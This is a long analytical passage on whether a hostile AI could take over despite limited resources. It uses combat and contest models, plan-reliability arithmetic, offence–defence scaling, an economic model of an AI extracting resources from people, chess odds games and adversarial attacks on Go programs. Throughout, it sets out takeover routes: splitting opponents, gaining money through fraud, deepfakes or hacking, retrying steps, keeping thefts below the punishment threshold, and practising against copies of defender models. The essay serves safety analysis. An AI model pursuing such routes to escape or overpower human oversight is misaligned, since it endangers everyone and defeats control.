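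Barak and Edelman also had a technical reason to doubt that AI would excel at long tasks. They noted that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, gets harder as tasks get longer. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 36% of 20-step attempts reach the reward, but fewer than one in 28,000 attempts with 200 steps do. AI agents have still become much better at tasks with many steps, but their reliability has improved more slowly. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture that Narayanan published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compares models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent succeeds consistently, whether it can tell that it has failed, and whether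 people can undo the damage when it fails.

An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so it could plan an attack that avoids the rest. Or it might fail at random on 30% of its attempts at any task. A plan with ten such steps would then work less than 3% of the time, unless the agent could notice its failures and try again. A failed step may also alert the target, so there may be no second try.

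*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists one from August 2026 that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Stronger models have come out since. Current models' weakness at tasks that need judgement still fits Barak and Edelman's view, but it could simply mean that long-range strategy is harder to learn. Barak and Edelman's central claim is that superhuman skill at strategy would bring little advantage, and nobody can test that until a system has such skill.

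If this argument is right, an AI would struggle to outcompete the rest of the world over many years. The argument applies less well to a sudden attack on the least protected hospital or power company, which may have no AI tools. It also depends on the defenders' AI staying loyal, which Karnofsky disputes.

### Keeping capable systems from becoming powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor want to borrow methods from engineering and computer security to limit how much power a capable system gets. One is "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Others are automatic circuit breakers, regular audits, and software that makes important actions reversible. They also expect that systems will have to earn responsibility, so a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as fast as possible would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of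 a factory.

A system that only pretends to behave well could pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it as well as commit it. They also want to put most defences where an attack would do its damage. For fraudulent emails, this means better spam filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work the same way whether a criminal, a criminal's AI or a rogue AI wrote the email.

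They mainly recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting who can have powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and because relying on a few well-guarded companies leaves everyone exposed if one of them fails. They admit this is a gamble, because making AI widely available would help defenders if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Their 2025 essay leaves out military AI, where people might deliberately give a capable system a great deal of power.

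Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology. That is a reason to expect slow economic change, but it offers little protection against attacks because, as they write in their May 2026 essay, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Safety then depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. They acknowledge in the essay that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

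The AI Futures Project agrees that restricting and monitoring AI would be useful while it is close to human level, but doubts that this would work against a superintelligence. It quotes a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that your adversary is either Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, or not-Mossad. In the joke, a good password is enough to stop not-Mossad, but nothing you do will stop Mossad. Spy agencies therefore don't just rely on computer security, but also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy.

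Greater capability also gives people a reason to loosen restrictions on an AI's access. An AI that can read a company's accounts, for example, would be more useful to the company if it could also make payments. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. An AI could then become powerful through access that people gave it, without hacking or deceiving anyone. Access limits would be most effective against goals that need control of money, infrastructure or weapons, but only while people were willing to forgo the benefits of removing the limits.

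### Experiments, factories and time

Many imagined attacks need something that does not exist yet, such as a new virus, microscopic machines or an army of robots. To make it, an AI would have to do experiments and build things, which takes time however fast it thinks. Narayanan's lecture gives the example of medical treatments, whose trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. The total time for a project is roughly

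$$T = \frac{T_{\text{thinking}}}{s} + T_{\text{physical}}$$

where *s* is how many times faster than a human the AI thinks. Suppose a weapon would take human scientists six years of thinking and four years of experiments and construction. An AI that thought 1,000 times as fast would do the thinking in about two days, but the project would still take four years.

A better thinker might need fewer experiments, though. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not safely speed up the testing. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less testing, and the group sees no reason why it could not learn even more efficiently. This would shorten the physical part of the work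 but not eliminate it, because some processes, such as bacterial growth, take just as long however capable the researcher is.

Limits on computing power and accuracy may prevent an AI from replacing its experiments with simulations. Yudkowsky's plan, in which mail-order proteins assemble into a primitive molecular machine, needs the AI to predict how molecules nobody has made will behave. The AI could in principle calculate this from quantum mechanics, but the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of electrons. With density functional theory, a common approximation, it usually grows as the cube of the size of the system, so a computer 1,000 times as powerful can handle only about ten times as many atoms. Approximations also introduce errors, and the AI may need a laboratory test to find out whether they matter.

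Some shortcuts avoid slow calculations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the quantum equations, which would have been hopelessly slow. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Nobody has a comparable archive for molecular machines, because nobody has built them. An AI would probably find other shortcuts, but it is much less likely to be able to design a complicated new kind of machine that works the first time.

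Forecasts of rapid progress sometimes assume that the AI already has the equipment it needs. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* includes nanofactories among the possibilities that three of the AI 2027 writers expect within a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that an AI able to produce a century of technological progress in one year will arrive within ten years of human-level AI, and a 25% chance that it will take more than 50 years. But it defines this AI as having independent control of resources like laboratories and factories, which a hostile AI would first have to get.

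Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the economy was fully automated. Richards and others conclude that it would therefore want to preserve humanity, just as humans want to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get resources without people knowingly helping it, for example by making money on financial markets, impersonating people with convincing fake video, or hacking into laboratories and military networks.

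Hiring people is a good answer to the claim that software can't do anything physical. Contractors routinely build things for customers they have never met, and they don't need to know what the things are for. But hired people work at human speed, deliveries arrive late, and a large project needs many workers who might ask questions. Some physical skills are also hard to buy. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that is difficult to learn from written instructions. Each requirement gives defenders a chance to intervene, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA. Even the AI Futures Project acknowledges that AI will face more barriers in industry, where people would have to build robots and refit factories, although it expects AI to help overcome them.

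The physical bottleneck is most serious for an AI trying to replace humanity and survive, because it would need its own power stations, mines and chip factories. The bottleneck is less serious for an AI that is not trying to survive, and least serious for an attacker that can use existing weapons.

### Which limits weaken as capability grows

Some of these limits are shortcomings of present AI systems. A more capable AI would make fewer mistakes, learn more from each experiment, and find it easier to earn money and seem trustworthy. The protection that defenders get from their own AI would last if both sides improved together but weaken if the attacker pulled ahead.

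Other limits would remain. Errors in predicting a chaotic system would still grow exponentially, tasks that people already do almost perfectly would leave little room for improvement, and cells would still take time to grow and concrete to cure. An AI's dependence on human labour would shrink mainly as robots and automated factories spread. More capable AI would speed that up, but people would have to build most of the early robots and factories. The remaining limits would mostly delay an attacker, which helps little unless the target is looking for signs of an attack. If an attacker needed four years to build a site, for example, an alert target would have four years to find it.

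## Formal models of a contest between unequal sides

The arguments so far don't establish how large a lead in intelligence an AI system would need to make up for a shortage of people, money and machines. Military theorists and economists have models of unequal contests that quantify such trade-offs. Nobody has measured the inputs for an AI system fighting a resisting world, so the figures in this section are invented for illustration unless they come from a named work.

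### Quality against numbers

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for two forces shooting at each other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives them for a battle between *R* red units and *G* green units:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -gG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = -rR$$

Here *t* is time, *g* is the rate at which one green unit destroys red units, and *r* is the rate at which one red unit destroys green units. It follows that $rR^2 - gG^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive at the start, only green can run out of units, so red wins. Each side's strength is therefore its quality (*r* or *g*) multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law. Numbers matter so much because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

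Under the square law, a side outnumbered 10 to 1 needs units more than 100 times as effective to win. At exactly 100 times, the two sides wipe each other out, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out. In MacKay's example, green units three times as effective as the reds lose to twice as many of them, because three is less than two squared.

Lanchester also proposed a linear law, in which strength is quality multiplied by numbers rather than by the square of numbers. It describes hand-to-hand fighting, where a larger army's extra soldiers have to wait their turn, and artillery firing at random into an area. A side outnumbered 10 to 1 needs 10 times the quality to match its opponent under the linear law and 100 times under the square law. At 1,000 to 1, the figures are 1,000 times and a million times.

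The square law assumes that everyone on the larger side can fight at once. MacKay shows that if the greens can fight half of the reds first and the other half afterwards, they win with nearly 60% of their force left. Splitting an enemy into *N* equal groups and fighting them one at a time divides its strength by *N*. The side outnumbered 10 to 1 would need 10 times the quality, instead of 100, if it could fight ten equal groups in turn. An AI could gain a similar advantage by keeping governments from realising that they faced the same enemy.

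Terrain can also stop a large force from using its numerical advantage. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023) reports that small armies of strong fighters did better in complex surroundings, both in a video game and in battles between real ants. CSIRO's *Ant warfare* explains that tunnels and rough ground make it harder for a large army to surround a small one.

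It is unclear which side would be outnumbered in a conflict with AI. Karnofsky's scenario has hundreds of millions of AI copies, far more than the world's computer security staff, so the square law might favour the AI in a fight over computer networks. But it would favour humans in a fight over the buildings that house the computers.

Lanchester's equations fit real battles poorly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tested the square law on the German force in the 1943 tank battle of Kursk, and its predictions were worse than guessing the average. MacKay reports that researchers who fitted the exponents to data got very different values for different battles. The equations leave out surprise, supplies and surrender, all of which would matter in a conflict with AI. To estimate *r* and *g* for such a conflict, researchers would need loss records from many exercises with different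 numbers on each side.

### How decisive an advantage is

In Lanchester's model the stronger side always wins. Economists often use a contest success function instead, which gives the weaker side some chance:

$$p = \frac{(cA)^m}{(cA)^m + D^m}$$

The attacker's chance of winning is *p*. *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defenders' resources, measured in the same units, such as dollars. The multiplier *c* represents the attacker's capability as the number of units of the defenders' resources that one unit of the attacker's is worth. The exponent *m* determines how decisive an advantage is. Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's model is the limiting case as *m* goes to infinity.

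Suppose the attacker has a thousandth of the defenders' resources. Its chance of winning is then:

| Capability multiplier *c* | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

The effect of *m* is easier to see if we write the chance of winning as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{cA}{D}\right)^m$$

Making the attacker ten times as capable multiplies its odds by $10^m$, which is about 3 if *m* is 0.5 and 100 if *m* is 2. So in this model, the effect of greater capability on an AI's chance of success depends mostly on *m*.

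Two people can therefore agree on how capable an AI is and still disagree about its chances of winning. If *m* is high, the AI almost certainly fails until its capability makes up for its lack of resources, and almost certainly wins soon after that. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the chess program Stockfish fits a high *m* and an AI well past the break-even point. Elkus's friction and Barak and Edelman's unpredictable world suggest a lower *m*, where even a huge lead leaves the outcome uncertain. But the larger role of luck at a low *m* also helps weak attackers. With *c* at 100, lowering *m* from 2 to 0.5 raises the attacker's chance from 1% to 24%. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests "rich-rewarding" when the exponent is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1.

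People also disagree about *c*. The break-even point doesn't depend on *m*, and in the table it is always at a multiplier of 1,000.

There is very little evidence about the right value of *m* for wars, let alone for conflicts with AI. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) found only a few attempts to estimate such functions from real fighting. The main source is a set of battles from 1600 to 1989 for which military historians rated qualities such as leadership and morale. Jia and Skaperdas report an analysis by Rotte and Schmidt in which better leadership raised the attacker's chance of victory by about 45 percentage points and better intelligence about the enemy raised it by about 26. Superior technology made no clear difference, while superior numbers mattered throughout the period. These results offer only limited support for expecting a brilliant AI strategist to win,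 because the historians already knew who had won each battle when they rated the leaders, and all of the leaders were human.

The formula itself may also be wrong. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of their ratio:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(D - cA)}}$$

Here *k* sets how much a given difference in strength matters. Elo ratings in chess also turn a difference into an expected score. Hirshleifer thought this version suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, in which the loser need not lose everything. With *k* at 0.01, an attacker with an effective strength of 10 against 100 has a 29% chance of winning, while one with 100 against 1,000 has about a 0.01% chance. The ratio formula with *m* at 1 gives 9% in both cases. The economist Hwang compared the two versions in 2009 and found no consensus about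 which is more realistic.

To measure *m* for AI attacks, researchers would have to stage many contests against active defenders, vary the attacker's capability and resources separately, and see how its odds of winning changed. They could do this for attacks on a company's network, but *m* might be quite different for a conflict with the whole world.

### Long plans and repeated attempts

The contest function treats a whole conflict as a single event, but most takeover scenarios have many steps. If a plan has *n* necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability *q*, the whole plan succeeds with probability $q^n$. A ten-step plan has about a 35% chance of success if each step has a 90% chance, and about a 90% chance if each step has a 99% chance. A small gain in the reliability of each step can therefore greatly increase a long plan's chance of success.

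An AI could also get this gain by retrying failed steps. If each step works 90% of the time and the AI gets a second try at any step that fails, each step's chance of success rises to 99% and the whole plan's to 90%. This assumes that the AI notices the failure, that the second try is independent of the first, and that the failure does no lasting damage. A program that fails to run is usually easy to fix and run again, but a bribe is harder to retry after an official has reported it to the police.

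Retries also give people more chances to notice the plan. If each step has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody has noticed is 36% after 20 steps but only 13% after 40. But defenders also need several steps to succeed. If they have to detect an attack, verify it and respond, and each step works 90% of the time, they stop only 73% of attacks.

Repeated attempts at the whole plan can make success likely even when each one will probably fail, because a takeover is by definition permanent and one success would be enough. For example, five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, give an 88% chance that at least one works.

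But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose they all depend on the same flaw in a power grid, and there is a 35% chance that the flaw exists. If it doesn't, all five attempts will fail. The target also learns. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds falls from 88% to 54%, and if people shut the AI down after its first attempt, it is only 35%. The attacker may learn too, especially if a failure reveals how the defences work. So the result depends largely on who learns faster and whether the attacker survives a failure.

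Researchers can measure AI success rates on some of the steps. To use those rates in this kind of calculation, they would also need to know how often alert defenders notice each step, whether failures tend to occur together, and how much each side improves after a failed attempt.

### When both sides invest more

Doubling both sides' resources changes nothing in the ratio formula, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that it would matter a lot in many conflicts. One of their examples is the Maginot Line, fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany invaded through Belgium, where the line did not reach. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap, and Germany's extra spending might not have offset that.

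Their model of cyberattacks follows the same logic. Both sides search for flaws in the defender's software, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of these is

$$S = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

where *N* is the total number of flaws, and *A* and *D* are now the numbers that the attacker's and defender's efforts are enough to find. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10 at random, the attacker ends up with about 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it has none. Greater investment by both sides first helps the attacker, who can exploit the gaps, and then helps the defender, who closes them. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for invasions, where defenders eventually have enough troops to hold the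 whole front.

The cyber model also limits what superior intelligence can do. If there are 100 flaws and the defender has found 90, an attacker that finds all 100 can use only 10. If the defender has found 99, the attacker can use only one, though one may be enough to get in. The model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, that nobody adds new ones, and that both sides draw at random from the same set. A much more intelligent attacker might instead find kinds of flaws that the defenders' tools always miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when the two sides tend to find the same flaws, so it would be useful to measure how often that happens when one side has a much better AI.

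Better tools also help only if people use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the defenders' eventual advantage depends on companies investing in security. A hospital that never installs updates gets little benefit from an AI that finds software flaws.

In other conflicts the defender may never be able to cover every opening. In a simple missile model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, the expected number of hits is

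$$S = Q A (1-P)^{D/A}$$

where *A* is the number of missiles and *D* the number of interceptors. *P* is the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a missile that gets through hits the target. With two interceptors for each missile, and *P* at 50%, a quarter of the missiles get through. That is about 2 or 3 out of 10, but 250 out of 1,000. Building more of both makes the target less safe, and interceptors get in one another's way long before they could form a wall.

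Garfinkel and Dafoe model only a single round of fighting, though they suspect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study suggesting that the attacker currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Deception is most useful to an attacker when the defences have gaps. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. If Germany could have fully defended every site, misleading it about the location would have achieved little. Similarly, an AI's skill at deception would be less useful against defenders who could guard everything, but that would be hard to do across the whole world.

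### If people cannot stop the AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers when a superintelligence that cares nothing for people would still do better by leaving them alive and productive. In the example, an AI that wants to make paperclips needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy or steal it. Thompson works through four cases in which the people's position gets progressively worse.

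In the first case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by cutting its computing power. The AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it as long as the threat of punishment is credible, meaning that people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some small thefts. An AI that understood this could keep each theft just small enough to go unpunished.

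In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but there are rival AIs that are equally strong. People can respond to theft by moving their production to a rival's territory. The AI therefore has a choice between taking everything now and taking a smaller amount in every period. It takes the smaller amount if

$$\delta (S - s) \geq S - T$$

*S* is now what the AI gets by taking everything once, *s* is what it gets in each later period after people have fled, and *T* is what it gets in each period if it restrains itself. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values the next period compared with this one. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI restrains itself when *δ* is at least 0.67.

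In the third case there are no rivals and people have nowhere to go. The same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything produce less afterwards. A patient AI therefore taxes them instead of taking everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire. Patience also depends on the AI's security. Bengio and colleagues observed that an AI that expects its developers to replace it has a reason to hurry.

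In the fourth case, the AI can take from people only once and has no long-term stake in them. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to survive, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It does so if $\beta \geq I/E$, where *E* is what it gains from the trade, *I* is what it gets by ignoring people, and *β* is how much it values zinc delivered later compared with zinc now. If *I* is 60 and *E* is 80, *β* must be at least 0.75. If *β* is lower, the AI leaves people alone at subsistence level. For this to work, people would have to hold back production together, even though each would be better off with more.

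Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither credibly threaten to punish it nor escape. The argument concerns how people would fare under a superintelligence that taxes everyone and that nobody can remove. Such an AI has already taken over, so the model gives some reason to think that a takeover might not lead to extinction, but little reason to think it would fail.

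Even that reassurance depends on the AI still needing what people produce. Thompson argues from comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a job to someone who is worse at it if your time is more valuable elsewhere. A superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people while it designed spacecraft. But people need land, food and energy, which the AI could use to run mining robots instead. If it could get at least as much each period without people as by taxing them, *s* would be at least as large as *T*, and no value of *δ* below 1 would satisfy the inequality. A patient AI would also be more willing to spend years building the robots.

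Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal, and people might be able to pay it to limit harm such as pollution if they had something it wanted. Economists could estimate what it would cost to run mines, power stations and chip factories without human workers, and track how quickly that cost falls, although nobody can observe a superintelligence's patience or payoffs today.

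## Games between unequal sides

In chess, people can measure how much skill makes up for a lack of resources, which nobody can do for a conflict with AI. Chess players have numerical ratings, and a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece. People have played more than a million odds games against programs that are far better than any human when the pieces are equal. Researchers have studied something like the reverse in the board game Go, where a weak player beats a superhuman program by finding a flaw in it.

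### Elo ratings

Chess uses Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

Here *d* is how many rating points the opponent is ahead. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect to score 50%. A player 400 points behind expects about 9%, and every further 400 points makes the odds ten times worse. A master has a rating of about 2,200, and a grandmaster must have reached 2,500. The ratings in this section are on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, because websites such as Lichess use their own scales.

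### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large a handicap an ordinary player needs to beat Stockfish 14, rated at an estimated 3,549. Titotal's own rating was about 1,100, converted from online ratings. With equal pieces, the rating formula gives such a player a one in 1.3 million chance of winning, and titotal suspects the real chance is lower. Titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it on Lichess at the highest level, where it takes about a second per move.

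| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's win rate | titotal's lead in material | Rating needed to do as well with equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | about 50 | about 2% | 15% | 2,750 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | 18% | 3,549 |
| A queen | 10 | 90% | 30% | 3,900 |

The lead in material is calculated with the traditional values of 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. A full set is worth 39 points, so Stockfish starts with 30 when it plays without its queen.

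Titotal avoided obvious mistakes and traded pieces at every opportunity. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, a lead of 39 points to 30 becomes 27 to 18, which increases it from 30% to 50%. Trading also leaves the program with fewer pieces to set traps with.

The last column converts the handicaps into rating points. A player would need a rating of about 3,900 to score 90% against a full-strength Stockfish, so the missing queen was worth about 2,800 points to titotal. (The figure for the rook is for a win rate of 1%. At 2%, it would be about 2,870.) The samples are small. Nine wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 55% to more than 99%, and the four games with two bishops are too few to support much of a conclusion.

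A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal found it far less useful. It starts in the corner and is hard to use until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. A resource may not help much if its owner can't use it early enough.

The value of an extra piece also depends on the skill of the player who has it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. For an average eight-year-old, it might make up for 50, because children that age often lose pieces by mistake. Titotal was skilled enough to use an extra queen against Stockfish, but as a child had often lost with the same advantage to titotal's father, a much weaker player than Stockfish.

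Titotal was responding to the AI safety educator Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, arguing that you can predict defeat without being able to predict the moves. Titotal objects that, by the same reasoning, you would have predicted an easy win for Stockfish without its queen. Titotal concludes that for any level of intelligence, there is some shortage of resources that it can't overcome.

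### Programs trained for odds

Stockfish was a poor choice for finding that limit, because its developers built it for normal games. It looks for the move that works best against strong replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against strong replies, so this method does little to favor the move most likely to confuse an amateur.

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, have adapted it for odds games, in which it starts with a handicap. They first used a setting called "contempt", which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. Later they trained separate neural networks for particular handicaps. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, each network was trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically between a version of Leela and a network that imitates human play. This taught the program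 which moves people are likely to miss.

A third change, described in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), concerned how the program looks ahead. With the usual method, the longer the program searches, the better it gets at finding the opponent's best reply, so it rejects tricks that would have worked on a human. Joshi's method stops improving the imagined opponent's replies after a set amount of search but keeps improving the program's own moves. With the usual method, extra search eventually made the program worse at winning from behind. In a test where it started without its queen against a fixed opponent, it won 35% of games when it searched 800 positions a move, but only 25% when it searched 20,000. With Joshi's method, it won 58% and 82% at the same search amounts. Against people online, the new method added about 150 points to the program's rating.

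The resulting program does the opposite of what titotal did. It avoids trades, even if it has to retreat a piece to a worse square, and steers towards unusual positions that people have rarely played. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to always choosing paper in rock-paper-scissors because your opponent keeps choosing rock, which works well until the opponent notices. Against an opponent as good as Leela, many of its moves would be mistakes.

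The strictest test was a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed (a few minutes for the whole game) on a home computer that ran up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents rated 2,166 on average. Every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess engine Stockfish, and some lost with 92%.

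Elite players have done badly against Leela at blitz, even with a large material advantage. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it had no rook. He drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela without a rook won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9.

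In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. According to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters and many international masters failed before the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won by 20 points to 14.

The table compares the ratings at which a human should break even.

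| Missing piece | Stockfish 14 | Leela, long games | Leela, blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | about 700 | about 1,800 | about 2,400 |
| Rook | about 1,800 | about 2,400 | about 2,900 |
| Knight | unknown | about 2,600 | above Nakamura |

The Stockfish figures are extrapolated from titotal's win rates using the Elo formula. The Leela figures come from the project's results and estimates, except the 1,800 for long games without a queen. That figure is the blitz figure minus 600 points, because people did 600 points better in long games than in blitz when Leela was missing a rook. On these rough numbers, specialised development raised the break-even point by about 600 points for a rook and 1,100 for a queen. An 1,100-rated amateur who could beat Stockfish without its queen nine times out of ten should expect to lose almost every game against Leela without its queen.

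Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, a forum discussion, objects to the blitz results because people make silly mistakes when they have only a few minutes. Kaufman replied there that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower in long games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, suggests that the online statistics overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or switch to a smaller handicap, and because Leela replies so quickly that opponents are tempted to hurry. These are good reasons to give the Jerusalem games more weight. Even there, Leela's break-even point without a rook was about master strength or better, and many of its opponents were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

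Leela still loses if the handicap is large enough. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat it after about nine attempts when it played without bishops or knights. So titotal was right that enough extra material beats any amount of skill, but the experiment greatly understated how much is needed. Estimating the limits of superhuman chess from Stockfish would have given a badly wrong answer, and Leela may not have reached those limits either. In December 2025, a new network made it about 50 points stronger when playing without a queen.

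### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. Their program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could not see the network's internal settings.

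The first attack exploited a technicality in Go, where the game ends when both players pass. The attacker got KataGo to pass while the official computer scoring rules put the attacker ahead. This won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker.

The new attacker found a much more serious flaw. The attacker let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attack won 72% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, far more than it needs to beat any human. It also worked on other Go programs without further training. Yet the attacker was otherwise so weak at Go that amateurs could beat it easily. Human experts learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help,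 to beat superhuman programs.

To fix this, KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this fix and two others.

- With the extra training examples, KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But a retrained attacker using a larger ring won 56% of games against the strongest network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.
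- The researchers also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 positions a move.
- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too.

The repairs helped. New attacks usually won less often when the program searched deeply, and at that depth the final version from the nine rounds was harder to attack than the original KataGo. But the basic flaw, which people can easily teach a beginner to avoid, remained after about 17 months of attempts to remove it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never meet an opponent that tries the ring.

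This is encouraging for people who might have to fight a superhuman AI, because the AI could have blind spots that they can exploit. But to find KataGo's blind spot, the attackers needed a copy that stayed the same while they lost to it repeatedly. An AI company could test a model on its own servers in the same way and look for weaknesses before anything went wrong. This would be much harder with a system that had escaped and was changing itself.

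A hostile AI could use the same method against its opponents. If thousands of companies relied on the same AI model to detect intruders, an attacker could obtain a copy and practise on it in private. Even if the model's average performance were superhuman, it could still be vulnerable to an attack that takes few resources, so defenders would need people or very different systems to check its work.

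### What carries over

Chess exaggerates how decisive a small advantage is. If we fit the contest success function to titotal's win rates, treating material as resources, the exponent *m* is somewhere between 20 and 50, compared with 0.5 to 2 in the previous section's examples. Chess has no weather, faulty equipment or subordinates who misunderstand their orders, so a modest lead in skill or material settles most games. On the other hand, a lead of 39 points to 30 is tiny compared with humanity's initial advantage over an AI that had only a few rented servers. Titotal admits that we can learn very little from the experiment about what would be the equivalent of a queen in a real conflict.

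The sides in chess also can't gain resources before the game starts. An AI could spend months earning money, copying itself and recruiting helpers, and might have made up much of its handicap by the time anyone opposed it. Chess players can turn pawns into queens during the game, but they can't win over the opponent's pieces, as an AI might by persuading people to help it. People could also use those months to build up their defences, and could bring in allies once they knew about the threat. Titotal suggests that they might win with the help of an AI less intelligent than the hostile one but easier to control.

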